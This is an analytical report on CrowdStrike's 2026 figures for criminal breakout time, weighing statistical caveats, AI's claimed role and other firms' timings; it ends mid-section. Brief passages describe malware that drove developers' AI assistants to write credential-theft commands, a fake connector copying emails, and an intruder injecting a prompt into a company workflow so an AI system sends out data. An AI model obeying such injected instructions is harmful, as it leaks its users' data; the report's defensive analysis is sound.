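The 70% in the same report is a fall in time, from 98 minutes in 2021 to 29 in 2025. Expressed as speed, that change is an increase of 238%. Of the 69-minute fall, 19 minutes came in 2025, a little over a quarter, though comparing the 65% with the 70% could suggest that nearly all of it came that year.

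| Change in average eCrime breakout time | Fall in time | Increase in speed | Percentage in CrowdStrike's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2025 (48 to 29 min) | 40% | 65% | 65% |
| 2021 to 2025 (98 to 29 min) | 70% | 238% | 70% |
| 2020 to 2025 (63 to 29 min) | 54% | 117% | – |

The last row uses an average that is not in the chart. CrowdStrike's 2021 blog post *The Myth of Part-time Hunting, Part 1* put the average for hands-on eCrime intrusions in 2020 at 1 hour and 3 minutes. This direct figure replaces the estimate of nearly five hours based on the 2020 average for all attackers. Most of the fall from 582 minutes in 2018 had therefore happened by 2020, and the eCrime average then rose by 35 minutes in 2021.

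The two years appear comparable because CrowdStrike described the scope of both averages in the same way. The average has roughly halved since 2020. A five-year chart would naturally start in 2021, but the average was high that year.

### What the report leaves out

The report doesn't state how many intrusions are behind the 29-minute average, although it includes other counts, such as the 281 groups CrowdStrike tracks and the 198 intrusions by a single ransomware group. If CrowdStrike timed 50 breakouts in 2025, one more that took ten hours would have raised the average to 40 minutes and erased more than half of the year's drop. With 1,000 breakouts, the same case would have added about 34 seconds.

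The report also omits the median and the share of breakouts under 30 minutes, which CrowdStrike (2022) put at 30% for the year to June 2022. That share has probably risen since. If it were still 30%, and those quick intrusions averaged 15 minutes, the other 70% would have to average only 35 minutes to give an overall mean of 29, so hardly any could have taken several hours.

An average of 29 minutes means that more than half of the 2025 breakouts took less than an hour. If half had taken an hour or more, the average would have been at least 30 minutes, even if the rest had taken no time at all. A security team that needed the full 60 minutes that CrowdStrike's 1-10-60 rule allows for containment would therefore have been too late for most of them. The 2024 average of 48 minutes did not guarantee that most breakouts took less than an hour, since that average is possible even if 80% of them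 took an hour.

The report also omits the rules for when timing starts and stops. It describes breaking out as moving from the first foothold to "high-value assets", but CrowdStrike's accompanying blog post defines breakout time as ending when the intruder moves onto "another system". An intruder who goes from a receptionist's laptop to a colleague's laptop has broken out under the blog post's definition but arguably not under the report's. CrowdStrike probably still measures by the broader definition, because it presents the five averages as one series and mentions no change.

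Many companies let employees use a single login for email, file storage and dozens of other online applications, so an intruder with such a login can open a second application within seconds. The average could change considerably depending on whether CrowdStrike counts this as reaching another system, because intrusions that deliberately used cloud services rose by 37% in 2025. CrowdStrike also extended its OverWatch threat-hunting service that year to data from other firms' security products. With more data, analysts may find an earlier starting point for an intrusion, which lengthens the measured time, or an earlier move to another system, which shortens it.

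CrowdStrike's other material on the report doesn't give the number of cases or the method either. The press release and the notes to the podcast episode *Speed, Stealth, and AI* (2026) repeat the two times and the 65%.

### How the average could fall without faster attackers

Better defence alone could have produced the fall in 2025, because the average excludes intruders who are stopped before they break out. Suppose five intruders break out after 10, 20, 30, 56 and 124 minutes, an average of 48 minutes. The next year, five intruders work at the same pace, but a security team ejects the slowest before it reaches a second machine. The remaining four average 29 minutes. These invented times reproduce CrowdStrike's averages for 2024 and 2025, and the company's calculation would show a 65% increase in speed even though no attacker became faster.

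The proportion of intruders that defenders would need to stop depends on how slow those intruders are. If defenders stop a fraction *p* of the intruders who would have broken out, and the rest average 29 minutes, the stopped intruders would have had to average 29 + 19/*p* minutes for the original average to be 48. That is 124 minutes if defenders stop one in five, as in the example, 3 hours and 39 minutes if they stop one in ten, and 6 hours and 49 minutes if they stop one in twenty. Breakouts of many hours were common enough in CrowdStrike's earlier data to make the last case plausible. Slightly better defence against the slowest intruders could, in principle, account for the whole fall in the average.

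CrowdStrike could settle this by publishing the number of intrusions that ended on the first machine and how long each one lasted. If defenders eject an intruder after an hour, that intruder would have needed more than an hour to break out. Statisticians call such an observation censored and have standard methods for including it. In the example, three of the five intruders break out within 30 minutes in both years, so the share stays at 60% and the attackers' speed has not changed. If the calculation leaves out the intruder who was stopped, the share appears to rise from 60% to 75%.

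If defenders in 2025 mainly stopped the quickest intruders, for example by automatically blocking common attack scripts, attackers sped up more than CrowdStrike's figures show.

The mix of criminals may have changed as well. The average covers only eCrime, so it excludes state groups, but it still depends on which criminals are most active. PUNK SPIDER, the group behind the Akira ransomware, was the most active group attacking large organisations in 2025. It carried out the 198 intrusions mentioned above, up 134% from about 85 in 2024. If PUNK SPIDER is faster than most criminals, its growth would have lowered the average, but CrowdStrike gives no breakout time for it.

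A shift towards faster groups is less likely than better defence to explain the whole fall in average breakout time. For example, if fast groups averaged 20 minutes and all others 62, the fast groups' share of breakouts would have had to grow from a third to almost four fifths within a year.

### Why the speed-up is probably real

Despite these possibilities, criminals probably did become faster in 2025. The average fell for the fourth year in a row, and CrowdStrike appears to have used the same definition throughout. Better defence alone could explain that pattern only if security teams had stopped a larger share of the slow intruders every year.

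Attackers' methods also give good reason to expect shorter breakout times. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that social engineering (deceiving people into giving access) was getting attackers into high-privilege systems sooner. He also told CyberScoop that they were "wriggling in between the seams" that separate cloud services, login systems and unmonitored network devices.

In one ransomware intrusion described in CrowdStrike's report, a group called BLOCKADE SPIDER took over the account of an employee in the victim's information security department. The group used that one account to read documents describing the company's network, and these guided its later movement. It also read the company's cyber insurance policies, possibly to help it set a ransom demand.

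The same account also gave the group access to the control panel of the victim's security software. The group found a rule there that suppressed alerts for certain users in one folder. The group extended the rule to all users, which let it keep malicious programs in that folder without setting off alarms. CrowdStrike does not give times for these steps, but an intruder without that account would have had to find the network plans and avoid the security software by slower means.

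This evidence makes a speed-up likely but does not establish its size. The 65% applies to the average of the intruders who broke out, and part of it may come from better defence or a different mix of criminals, so it does not show that any particular group worked 65% faster than the year before. Security teams still have less time to respond, because the intruders who get past the first machine now do so sooner on average, whatever the cause.

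### The 27-second breakout

CrowdStrike has published almost nothing about its fastest case, the 27-second breakout. The report does not identify the intruder, the victim or the month, and it does not explain how the intruder got in or what happened on the second machine. An outsider cannot tell whether a person or a script moved to the second machine. CrowdStrike gave more detail about the 2020 breakout of 4 minutes and 7 seconds, enough to show which events marked its start and end.

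PUNK SPIDER was so active that it could have set the 27-second record, but nothing CrowdStrike has published attributes the case to it. The report's web page may give the impression that it did, because the name "Punk Spider" appears directly above "27 sec". The names on the page are probably captions for the company's illustrations of the groups. "OPERATOR PANDA", the name of one Chinese group, appears above a statistic about Chinese groups in general. On the page for an online briefing, CrowdStrike's *AI-Accelerated Threat Landscape* (2026), "Punk Spider" appears beside an invitation to learn about AI-enabled attackers.

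A breakout in 27 seconds is possible, but any explanation of this one is inference. A person barely has time to type a few commands in 27 seconds, let alone explore a network and search for passwords. The intruder may already have had a working password for the second machine, perhaps bought from a broker or stolen in an earlier intrusion. They may also have prepared a script that tried to log in to other machines as soon as the first connection succeeded. In either case, the move itself took 27 seconds, but that time doesn't include the earlier preparation.

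The 27-second figure may also be too low because CrowdStrike started the clock late. Suppose an intruder spends three days on a machine without CrowdStrike's sensor, then logs in to a monitored computer and reaches another one 27 seconds later. If the analysts find no trace of the earlier activity, they would take the login to the monitored computer for the initial access and record a breakout time of 27 seconds instead of about three days. CrowdStrike's analysts know about this problem and may well have ruled it out for a case they publicise so widely, but the company has not described checking for it.

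A firm with different customers can record a very different fastest time. *Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (2026), written by Feminella and Keyes for the security company ReliaQuest, puts the fastest breakout among the company's 2025 incidents at four minutes, nearly nine times as long as CrowdStrike's 27 seconds.

The 27-second record, if accurate, is shorter than the one minute that the 1-10-60 rule allows for detection alone, as was the previous record of 51 seconds. Only software that automatically blocks the move or isolates the first machine could stop an intruder that fast. Meyers expects records to keep falling, and told CyberScoop that milliseconds might eventually be possible. In an interview that SiliconANGLE reported in September 2026, he still gave the 29-minute average and the 27-second record as the current figures.

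### The law-firm theft

The report covers breakout time in half a page, and the same page describes CHATTY SPIDER's theft from an American law firm. The group telephoned an employee, and CrowdStrike's timeline begins when the employee granted access through Quick Assist, a Microsoft program that lets a technician control someone else's computer. The timeline therefore excludes any time the caller spent persuading the employee.

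| Time after access | What the group did |
|---|---|
| 2 min 11 s | Opened Privnote, a website for sending notes |
| 2 min 24 s | Downloaded the file transfer program WinSCP |
| 2 min 44 s | Ran WinSCP, but a firewall blocked the connection |
| 2 min 54 s | Opened Google Drive |
| 3 min 16 s to 39 min 56 s | Went through files and folders on the computer |
| 4 min 3 s to 1 h 25 min 45 s | Moved to copy data to Google Drive |

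The group switched to Google Drive ten seconds after the firewall blocked its first attempt. That suggests it either had a second method ready or was used to improvising. The firewall delayed the theft by only 79 seconds because it did not stop traffic to a file storage service that many firms use every day.

CrowdStrike describes the "four minutes" in slightly different ways. The foreword and the press release state that exfiltration began within four minutes of initial access. The attempt with WinSCP fell within four minutes but failed, and the timeline puts the start of the Google Drive attempt three seconds after the four-minute mark, a delay that makes no practical difference. CrowdStrike's infographic gives four minutes as the time the group took "to attempt to exfiltrate sensitive data", which is more careful because it doesn't imply that the group had taken any data by then.

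CrowdStrike gives neither the time at which OverWatch detected the theft nor the amount of data that had already left, so it is unclear how much data the detection saved. The copying began about four minutes into the intrusion and lasted more than 80 minutes, so the defenders had far longer than four minutes to limit the damage. Containing the intrusion after ten minutes would have interrupted the copying about six minutes after it began, while taking an hour would have given the group nearly 56 minutes to copy files.

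The group never moved to a second machine, so the theft did not count toward the 29-minute average. A law firm that measured its readiness only against breakout time could overlook the attack most likely to affect it.

### Valid accounts and unmonitored devices

The 2026 report's title calls 2025 the "Year of the Evasive Adversary", and CrowdStrike links speed mainly to attackers evading detection by using real accounts and approved software. Attackers abused valid accounts in 35% of the cloud incidents in its data. The share of detections that involved no malware rose to 82%, from 79% in 2024.

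That rise of three percentage points is small compared with the 40% fall in average breakout time. If valid accounts explain much of the fall, intruders must have obtained more powerful accounts or used them more efficiently. The malware-free share doesn't measure either change.

The other main part of CrowdStrike's account is unmonitored devices, which include firewalls, employees' own phones and computers, contractors' systems and anything else without a sensor or similar security software. The report cites an investigation in which PUNK SPIDER found an unpatched webcam on a company's network and ran its ransomware from there, encrypting files on other computers through shared folders. This meant the group did not have to run the ransomware on a computer with security software.

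The same devices make breakout time harder to measure. If an intruder enters through an unmonitored firewall, CrowdStrike may miss the start and record too short a time. If the intruder enters through a monitored laptop and moves first to an unmonitored server, CrowdStrike may miss that move, count a later one as the breakout, and record too long a time. The growing use of such devices could bias the average in either direction, and CrowdStrike has not published the share of its 2025 breakouts that began on a machine it monitored.

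## What the 2026 report says AI contributed

In publicity for its 2026 report, CrowdStrike gives AI a large part in the faster breakouts of 2025, but it claims less in the report itself. The company wrote in its press release that average breakout time fell to 29 minutes "as AI accelerated attacks". George Kurtz, the chief executive, wrote in the report's foreword that AI had shortened "the time from initial access to impact". But neither the report's half page on breakout time nor its seven-page chapter on AI mentions the other subject.

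| CrowdStrike text, February 2026 | Wording on AI and speed |
|---|---|
| Press release | The average fell "as AI accelerated attacks" |
| Foreword to the report | AI shortened "the time from initial access to impact" |
| Report, breakout time | No mention of AI |
| Report, AI chapter | AI "primarily enhances established tactics"; no mention of breakout time |
| Executive summary and blog post | Speed and AI appear as separate findings |
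| Podcast notes | The 29 minutes comes under the remark that AI "isn't the only factor" |

The press release doesn't quite say that AI caused the fall in breakout time, since "as" can mean "while". Most readers will take it to mean "because", especially under a headline about AI accelerating adversaries. Kurtz did assert a cause, writing that AI had sped up phishing and automated reconnaissance. But phishing comes before initial access, and "impact" usually means theft or encryption, which may come hours after the attacker reaches a second machine. Only reconnaissance inside the network falls within the breakout period.

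Kurtz made the link again in CRN's *CrowdStrike CEO George Kurtz On Explosive AI Growth Potential For Partners* (2026). Asked how much AI was accelerating attacks, he cited the fall in average breakout time from 48 minutes to 29 and the 27-second record. Those figures don't measure how much of the change came from AI. He also said that attackers were using AI "in all these attacks", sometimes to automate the whole chain of tools. The 2026 report, which covers 2025, doesn't support so broad a statement, though Kurtz may have had newer attacks in mind.

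The press release also misstates the report's figure for zero-day vulnerabilities. In the report, CrowdStrike's count of zero-days that attackers exploited before public disclosure rose 42% from 2024 to 2025. The press release instead says that "42% of vulnerabilities were exploited before public disclosure", which turns the increase into a share. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) repeated the mistake, while CrowdStrike's blog post and CyberScoop gave the figure correctly.

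CrowdStrike made a similar change to a statistic about chatbots, writing on the report's web page that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more than any other model. According to the report, the forum users included people who were not criminals, and the number mainly reflected ChatGPT's general popularity. Mentions rose when a company released a new model or a service broke down. The mentions are therefore weak evidence of how much criminals use AI, and they don't show how fast criminals break out.

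### What the 89% counts

CrowdStrike's main statistic on AI is that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", its label for attackers known to have used AI somewhere in their operations, rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. The figure includes these attackers' operations that didn't involve AI, so a group that used AI only to translate a single email could have all its attacks counted.

The press release's subheading shortened this to "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%", which changes the meaning. Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Analysis Paints Worsening Cybersecurity Picture* (2026) then reported an 89% increase in attacks "enabled by" AI. In its later 2026 Threat Hunting Report, CrowdStrike (2026) returned to wording closer to the original, "AI-enabled adversary activity".

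A chart in the AI chapter suggests how CrowdStrike did the counting. It covers four groups and shows the number of incidents in each year. The groups and the percentages appear to run in the same order, which gives these pairs:

| Group | Use of AI in the chart | Increase in incidents | Type of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOUS CHOLLIMA | False identities and a coding assistant | 109% | North Korean state |
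| PUNK SPIDER | AI-generated scripts during attacks | 134% | Criminal |
| FANCY BEAR | LAMEHUG malware | 16% | Russian state |
| RENAISSANCE SPIDER | Translated lures | 88% | Criminal |

Other parts of the report support the pairing. CrowdStrike wrote that FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's activity doubled, which fits the 109% figure. The 134% figure matches the rise in PUNK SPIDER's total intrusions, a count unrelated to AI.

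The chart's title is about AI threats, but its 134% increase matches the increase in PUNK SPIDER's total intrusions, so it almost certainly plots all of them. If the group had used AI in 5 of its roughly 85 intrusions in 2024 and 50 of its 198 in 2025, its use of AI would have grown tenfold, but the chart would still show 134%. It would show the same increase if the group had used AI less often in 2025. A chart limited to intrusions involving AI would show 134% only if their share of the total had stayed the same, but CrowdStrike wrote that PUNK SPIDER was increasingly using AI-generated scripts.

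CrowdStrike doesn't state how many groups the 89% covers, or whether it used the same list of groups for both years. Using different lists could change the figure substantially. Suppose the groups known to use AI in 2024 carried out 100 attacks that year and 100 in 2025, and CrowdStrike then discovered that other groups, which carried out 89 attacks in 2025, also used AI. If it added those groups' attacks to the 2025 total but not to the 2024 total, it would report an 89% increase even if no group had become more active. The chart suggests that it compared the same groups in both years, at least for those four.

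The increase may also have little to do with AI. CrowdStrike wrote that most groups that had adopted AI attacked more often than in 2024, but it gave no comparable figure for groups not known to use AI. Groups that attack more often also leave more evidence, so analysts are more likely to catch them using AI and add them to the list.

None of this measures speed. Using AI may save a group enough work to attack more victims without shortening its breakout time, because the work saved may come before the intrusion or after the breakout. The 89% figure also includes state groups, which the 29-minute average excludes.

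### AI-written scripts and AI agents

To lower the average, AI has to save criminals time between initial access and reaching a second machine. The closest example in the report is PUNK SPIDER, a group that used scripts generated by Google's Gemini to extract passwords from the database of Veeam, a backup program. Backup software has to log in to the machines it copies, so an intruder who obtains its stored passwords may be able to enter many of those machines.

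However, companies usually run backup software on a server. Unless PUNK SPIDER broke in through that server, it had already reached a second machine when it ran the script, so the breakout was over. CrowdStrike doesn't say how far into the intrusion the script ran. It also found that PUNK SPIDER probably used scripts from the Chinese model DeepSeek to shut down databases and destroy forensic evidence. Intruders normally do both late, because a stopped database is easy to notice and there is little evidence to destroy at the start.

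How much time an AI-generated script saves depends on how the attacker would otherwise have done the job. Ransomware groups had shared ready-made tools for years, and the head of OverWatch mentioned them when he explained the 92-minute average of 2021. If PUNK SPIDER could have used an existing tool, AI saved it little time during the intrusion. The saving is larger when an intruder reaches an unfamiliar system and would otherwise have to learn how it works. Kurtz told CRN that AI-generated scripts help attackers who aren't experts in every platform they might land on.

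CrowdStrike expects moderately resourced groups such as PUNK SPIDER to gain the most from AI. It says AI-generated scripts can significantly improve supporting tasks without fundamentally changing how groups operate. That is consistent with somewhat faster breakouts, but CrowdStrike doesn't give PUNK SPIDER's breakout times or say how many of the group's 198 intrusions involved such scripts. Criminals were also using AI-generated scripts in 2024, so that year's 48-minute average may already include some of the benefit.

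An AI agent could save much more time than a script, because it can read the result of one command and choose the next within seconds. CrowdStrike found evidence that some attackers had run operations through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with little human oversight, but said attackers had "evidently not adopted these methods at scale".

A few such cases would hardly change the average. Suppose every intrusion run by an agent broke out in one minute and all the others still averaged 48 minutes. Agents would have had to run about 40% of the breakouts to bring the average down to 29 minutes. If they had run 5%, the average would have fallen by a little over two minutes. An agent could have set the 27-second record, but CrowdStrike hasn't attributed it to AI.

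AI may have slowed some intruders down. CrowdStrike wrote that less skilled attackers often make mistakes when they use AI output because they can't recognise its errors. Kurtz told CRN that AI was "minting new adversaries with less skill", though he thought agents made up for this. Novices who broke out slowly would raise the average. If a tenth of breakouts came from novices who took three hours, and the rest averaged 29 minutes, the overall average would be 44 minutes.

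### AI use outside the breakout period

Much of the chapter's evidence concerns deception. RENAISSANCE SPIDER used AI to translate its ClickFix lures, which use a false error or verification message to persuade the victim to run malicious code, into Ukrainian. Chinese intelligence services used AI to invent consulting firms and approach former American officials on job sites. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA used it to create false identities, manage several messaging accounts at once, and do the programming work for jobs it obtained by fraud.

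A better lure helps an attacker get in, but breakout time is measured only from that point. Fortune (2025) nevertheless credited such methods with the previous year's fall in breakout time from 62 minutes to 48. Its article quoted CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, Elia Zaitsev, and described fraudulent help-desk emails that AI had made more polished.

Lures can shorten breakouts indirectly if they give the attacker a more powerful account. ReliaQuest (2026) explained its own fast breakout times this way: intruders who start with an administrator's rights can skip the search for better passwords, and AI helps attackers produce more lures. By this explanation, AI contributes to speed only if it changes which accounts attackers obtain. Deceiving more employees with limited access would increase intrusions without making breakouts faster. CrowdStrike doesn't report which kinds of accounts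 attackers obtained with AI-written lures.

In mid-2025, the group FANCY BEAR sent malware called LAMEHUG to Ukrainian government targets. Inside the victim's network, the program got some of its commands by sending fixed written requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, a Chinese AI model available online. One request was for commands to collect information about the computer and its network, and another was for commands to copy the user's documents. The program then sent the information and documents to the group.

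This method may have helped LAMEHUG avoid antivirus software that searches files for known malicious commands, but it did little to make the malware faster. The requests never changed, and the group had set the model to give predictable answers, so it could have written the commands into the program and avoided waiting for a reply. CrowdStrike found no meaningful gain in effectiveness or sophistication over ordinary malware and said the campaign was probably an experiment. In the press release, CrowdStrike left out this assessment and presented LAMEHUG as an example of accelerating AI use. FANCY BEAR is a state group, so even a faster LAMEHUG would not have affected the eCrime average.

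The press release also highlighted the abuse of AI tools at more than 90 organisations. In August 2025 an unidentified attacker uploaded malicious packages for Nx, a system for building software, to a public code library. The code could use AI assistants already installed on developers' computers, including Claude and Gemini, to generate commands for stealing login data and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the code. CrowdStrike doesn't say how many of them had assistants that produced working commands, or how many had anything stolen.

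The Nx code acted by itself on the first computer, so these cases would not normally have a breakout time. Stolen logins could speed up a later intrusion, but its breakout time would be measured separately. In the same chapter, CrowdStrike described a fake connector that copied users' emails to the attacker and attacks on a platform for building AI agents. The attackers in those cases targeted AI systems and did not need to use AI.

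Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Security Boulevard that AI could act as a kind of insider threat. An intruder with a stolen password might insert a prompt into a company's automated workflow and have the AI system send out data. If the AI system already had access to the data, the intruder might not need to move to another machine, as in the law-firm theft.

CrowdStrike's remaining examples mostly concern preparation. Two ransomware programs had the same encryption flaws as templates from WormGPT, an AI model without the usual safeguards. Other groups probably used AI to help build the files that deliver their malware. Such help can considerably reduce the effort an attack takes, but the work is finished before the intruder gains access.

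### The fall compared with the earlier trend

The strongest numerical evidence for an effect of AI is that breakout time fell faster in 2025 than before. From 2021 to 2024, the average fell from 98 minutes to 48, or about 21% a year. At that rate, it would have reached 38 minutes in 2025, but it fell to 29. The earlier trend therefore accounts for about ten minutes of the year's 19-minute fall, but not the other nine.

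The size of that gap depends on how one extends the trend. The average fell by nearly 17 minutes a year from 2021 to 2024, and continuing at that rate gives 31 minutes for 2025, close to the actual 29. The same rate would put the average below zero in 2027, so a constant percentage fall is a better long-run assumption, but one year of data isn't enough to tell which fits better. If the trend starts from the 63 minutes CrowdStrike reported for 2020, the average fell by only about 7% a year, which gives 45 minutes for 2025. These projections leave 2 to 16 minutes of the drop unexplained.

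Even a nine-minute reduction would require a large effect from AI. If criminals used AI in half of the breakouts, it would have had to cut their average time from 38 minutes to 20. If they used it in one breakout in ten, AI could not account for the nine minutes even if it had cut the time of those breakouts to zero. CrowdStrike doesn't publish the share of breakouts that involved AI.

The timing is consistent with AI having contributed. CrowdStrike says attackers became more fluent with AI during 2025, and ReliaQuest, another security company, saw breakouts speed up in the same year. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* reported that ReliaQuest attributed the faster breakouts to automation and AI, and that 80% of ransomware groups used one or both. But a group that used only ordinary scripts, which criminals were writing long before AI could,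 would count towards the 80%.

### Earlier falls and other causes

Most of the fall in criminals' average breakout time since 2018 came before they had capable chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By then the average had dropped from 582 minutes in 2018 to 84 in 2022, which is 90% of the total fall in minutes to 2025. The average shrank to about a seventh of its 2018 level by 2022, and then to about a third of its 2022 level by 2025.

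One weakness of this argument is that CrowdStrike may have counted intrusions differently in 2018. In the more consistent series that starts with 2021, the average fell by 69 minutes, and 55 of those came after 2022, in the chatbot period. The 2018 figure therefore can't rule out an important role for AI since then.

CrowdStrike's own explanations from 2023 are better evidence against the claim. In an interview reported in SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike’s evolution in counter-adversary operations* (2023), Meyers gave an average breakout time of 79 minutes and a record of seven, both from that summer's Threat Hunting Report. He said attackers were getting faster every year. He explained that a year earlier they had relied on Word documents containing malicious code and a regular set of hacking tools, but now they were stealing logins through deception and moving with tools the targeted company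 already used. The article mentions AI only as something CrowdStrike used for defence.

The average breakout time fell by 22 minutes in 2023 and by 19 minutes in 2025. If stolen logins and legitimate tools could produce most of the 2023 fall, they could also have produced most of the 2025 fall. Both are still prominent in the 2026 report, so AI isn't necessary to explain a fall of this size.

Another possible cause is quicker cooperation between criminal groups, which does not require AI. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reported data from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, on intrusions in which one group gains access and passes it to another. The median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's malware directly.

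Mandiant found such handovers in 4% of its 2022 investigations. If 4% of the breakouts in CrowdStrike's 2022 average had included an eight-hour wait, those waits would have added about 19 minutes to the average. If they had disappeared by 2025, the average would have fallen substantially. This is only an illustration, because Mandiant's eight-hour figure is a median from different cases, the change took three years, and CrowdStrike may not always measure from the first group's break-in.

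AI probably made some criminals faster in 2025, particularly those who needed scripts for unfamiliar systems. The published evidence doesn't show that AI was the main cause of the fall in breakout time, and the report doesn't compare intrusions with and without AI.

### A comparison that would settle it

CrowdStrike could test the claim with its own records by comparing breakout times in two sets of criminal intrusions from the same year, one with signs of AI use before the intruder reached a second machine and one without. The two sets should match in how the intruders got in and what access rights they started with, since someone with an administrator's password will be quick with or without AI. The comparison should also include intruders whom defenders stopped on the first machine. PUNK SPIDER's intrusions would be a good place to start, because the group carried out about 280 over two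 years and used AI-generated scripts in some of them.

Such a comparison would still count some AI-assisted intrusions as done without AI, because an intruder who asks a chatbot for help on a separate computer leaves no sign of it in the victim's network. That would make the effect of AI look smaller. But more capable groups may adopt AI sooner, which would make the effect look larger.

An experiment could avoid both problems. Companies already pay testers to attack their networks. Researchers could give such testers identical copies of a network, randomly assign half the testers to work with AI, and time how long each takes to reach a second machine from the same starting point. The result would show how much time AI can save. To estimate its effect on the 29-minute average, CrowdStrike would also need to know how often criminals use AI at that stage.

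### Adam Meyers's view

In the press release, Meyers called the situation "an AI arms race" and breakout time "the clearest signal of how intrusion has changed". He said AI was "compressing the time between intent and execution", a phrase that also appears in Kurtz's foreword. That interval starts when an attacker decides to act, so it includes choosing a victim, writing lures and preparing tools. The evidence in the AI chapter supports a claim about this interval better than one about breakout time.

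On the day the report was released, Meyers told CyberScoop that social engineering and gaps between monitored systems explained the fast breakout times. He mentioned AI only in a forecast, saying he expected an explosion within three to nine months in attackers using it to find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities. That would give intruders more ways in, but would not necessarily help them reach the second machine sooner.

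In its podcast notes that day, CrowdStrike quoted another of his predictions: "I think AI is going to be the malware." By September, he said such attacks were already happening. In SiliconANGLE's *Agentic AI is compressing attacker intrusion timelines to minutes* (2026), he contrasted the 29-minute average with entire operations that AI agents had completed in minutes.

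## Other investigators' timings in 2026

ReliaQuest's average breakout time also fell in 2025, from 48 minutes to 34. Other large security firms time different parts of an intrusion. Most of their figures for the fastest attackers fell too, but the typical time to steal data stayed at about two days, and intruders in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed for longer than in 2024.

ReliaQuest, which runs security operations for its customers, based its figures on what Feminella and Keyes described as thousands of incidents from 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) from Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers more than 750 cases from October 2024 to September 2025. *Nowhere, man* (2026), from the British security company Sophos, uses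 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2026* is dated 1 October 2026, and Coker (2026) described its findings in *Microsoft*, an article for Infosecurity Magazine.

The table groups the figures by what each firm timed. A dash means that the source gives no figure.

| Interval | Firm | Sample | Latest figure | Earlier figure | View of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
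| Initial access to second machine | ReliaQuest | Thousands of incidents, 2025 | Average 34 min; fastest 4 min | 48 min; 27 min (2024) | AI and automation explain the speed |
| Initial access to first attempt on the central login server | Sophos | 661 cases, Nov 2024 to Oct 2025 | Median 3.4 h | – ("70%" change in speed) | No sea change for defence |
| First group's access to second group's access | Mandiant | Investigations in 2025 | Median 22 s | More than 8 h (2022) | Breaches not the direct result of AI |
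| Initial compromise to confirmed data theft | Unit 42 | 750+ cases, Oct 2024 to Sept 2025 | Fastest quarter within 72 min; median 2 days | 285 min; about 2 days (2024) | AI is a "force multiplier" |
| Initial access to data theft | ReliaQuest | Thousands of incidents, 2025 | Fastest 6 min | 4 h 29 min (2024) | AI and automation explain the speed |
| Start of attack to data theft | Sophos | 661 cases, Nov 2024 to Oct 2025 | 78.83 h (mean or median not stated) | – | No sea change for defence |
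| Initial access to discovery | Mandiant | Investigations in 2025 | Median 14 days | 11 days (2024) | Breaches not the direct result of AI |
| Initial access to discovery | Sophos | 661 cases, Nov 2024 to Oct 2025 | Median 3 days | – | No sea change for defence |
| Several steps after the break-in | Microsoft, as reported by Coker | – | "Minutes" | "Days" | AI cut the time |

### Why the figures differ

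A single intrusion could match most of these figures. Suppose a criminal group breaks into a company at nine on Monday morning, and a partner group has access 22 seconds later. The partner reaches a second machine at 9:34 and tries to get into the central login server at 12:24. It copies the company's files on Wednesday morning, and the company notices on Thursday. The attack could be timed at 22 seconds, 34 minutes, more than three hours, two days or three days, depending on which of these events ends the measurement.

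The firms also see different intrusions. Companies usually call an incident-response firm once an attack has succeeded, and Unit 42 wrote that each of its cases had reached the point where the victim's own security team needed backup. A firm that monitors networks continuously also sees the intruders it stops early. Sophos does both kinds of work, and its median time to discovery was two days among the customers it monitors and five days among those who called for help. Monitored customers made up 69% of its cases. If that share had been smaller, the overall median of three days would probably have been longer, even with the same attackers.

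The victims also differ in size. In Sophos's sample, 84% of the organisations had fewer than 1,000 employees, while Unit 42 noted a trend in its own work towards larger organisations with more mature security. SANS, a training organisation, compared the 2026 reports and pointed out that each firm's statistics are specific to what that firm sees. A year-to-year change in one firm's data is therefore more informative than a difference between two firms, provided the first firm's customers and methods stayed much the same.

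### Reaching a second machine

ReliaQuest's average is the fairest comparison with CrowdStrike's, because both firms time the same step over the same calendar year. Both happened to report an average of 48 minutes for 2024. ReliaQuest's average then fell by 29% and CrowdStrike's by 40%. The gap looks wider in the firms' publicity because CrowdStrike reports a 65% increase in speed, while ReliaQuest reports a 29% fall in time. Calculated CrowdStrike's way, ReliaQuest's figure would be 41%.

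The remaining five-minute difference between the 2025 averages could come from which cases each company counts. CrowdStrike counts only intrusions by criminals, while ReliaQuest describes its sample only as customer incidents. If criminals in ReliaQuest's data also averaged 29 minutes, and one breakout in thirty was an espionage case that took three hours, the overall average would be 34 minutes.

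ReliaQuest's data make it much less likely that the fall in breakout time was specific to CrowdStrike's customers or its way of counting. They don't rule out better defence as a cause, because ReliaQuest's average, like CrowdStrike's, leaves out intruders stopped on the first machine.

Feminella and Keyes also reported that 47% of incidents began with high-privilege access. This helps explain why breakout times are short, but it would explain their fall since 2024 only if that percentage had risen.

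In a press release that appears in CIO Influence's *Threat Actors Achieve Lateral Movement in as Little as 4 Minutes* (2026), ReliaQuest says organisations that use AI and automation can contain a threat within four minutes, compared with up to 16 hours for others. Four minutes would be fast enough to stop an intruder who needs 34, as long as an alert came promptly. ReliaQuest sells this kind of automation, and "up to 16 hours" describes the slowest cases, so most customers would probably see a smaller difference.

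### Reaching the central login server

Sophos measures how long attackers take to make their first attempt, successful or not, to compromise Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts and checks logins on most companies' Windows networks. The median was 3.4 hours.

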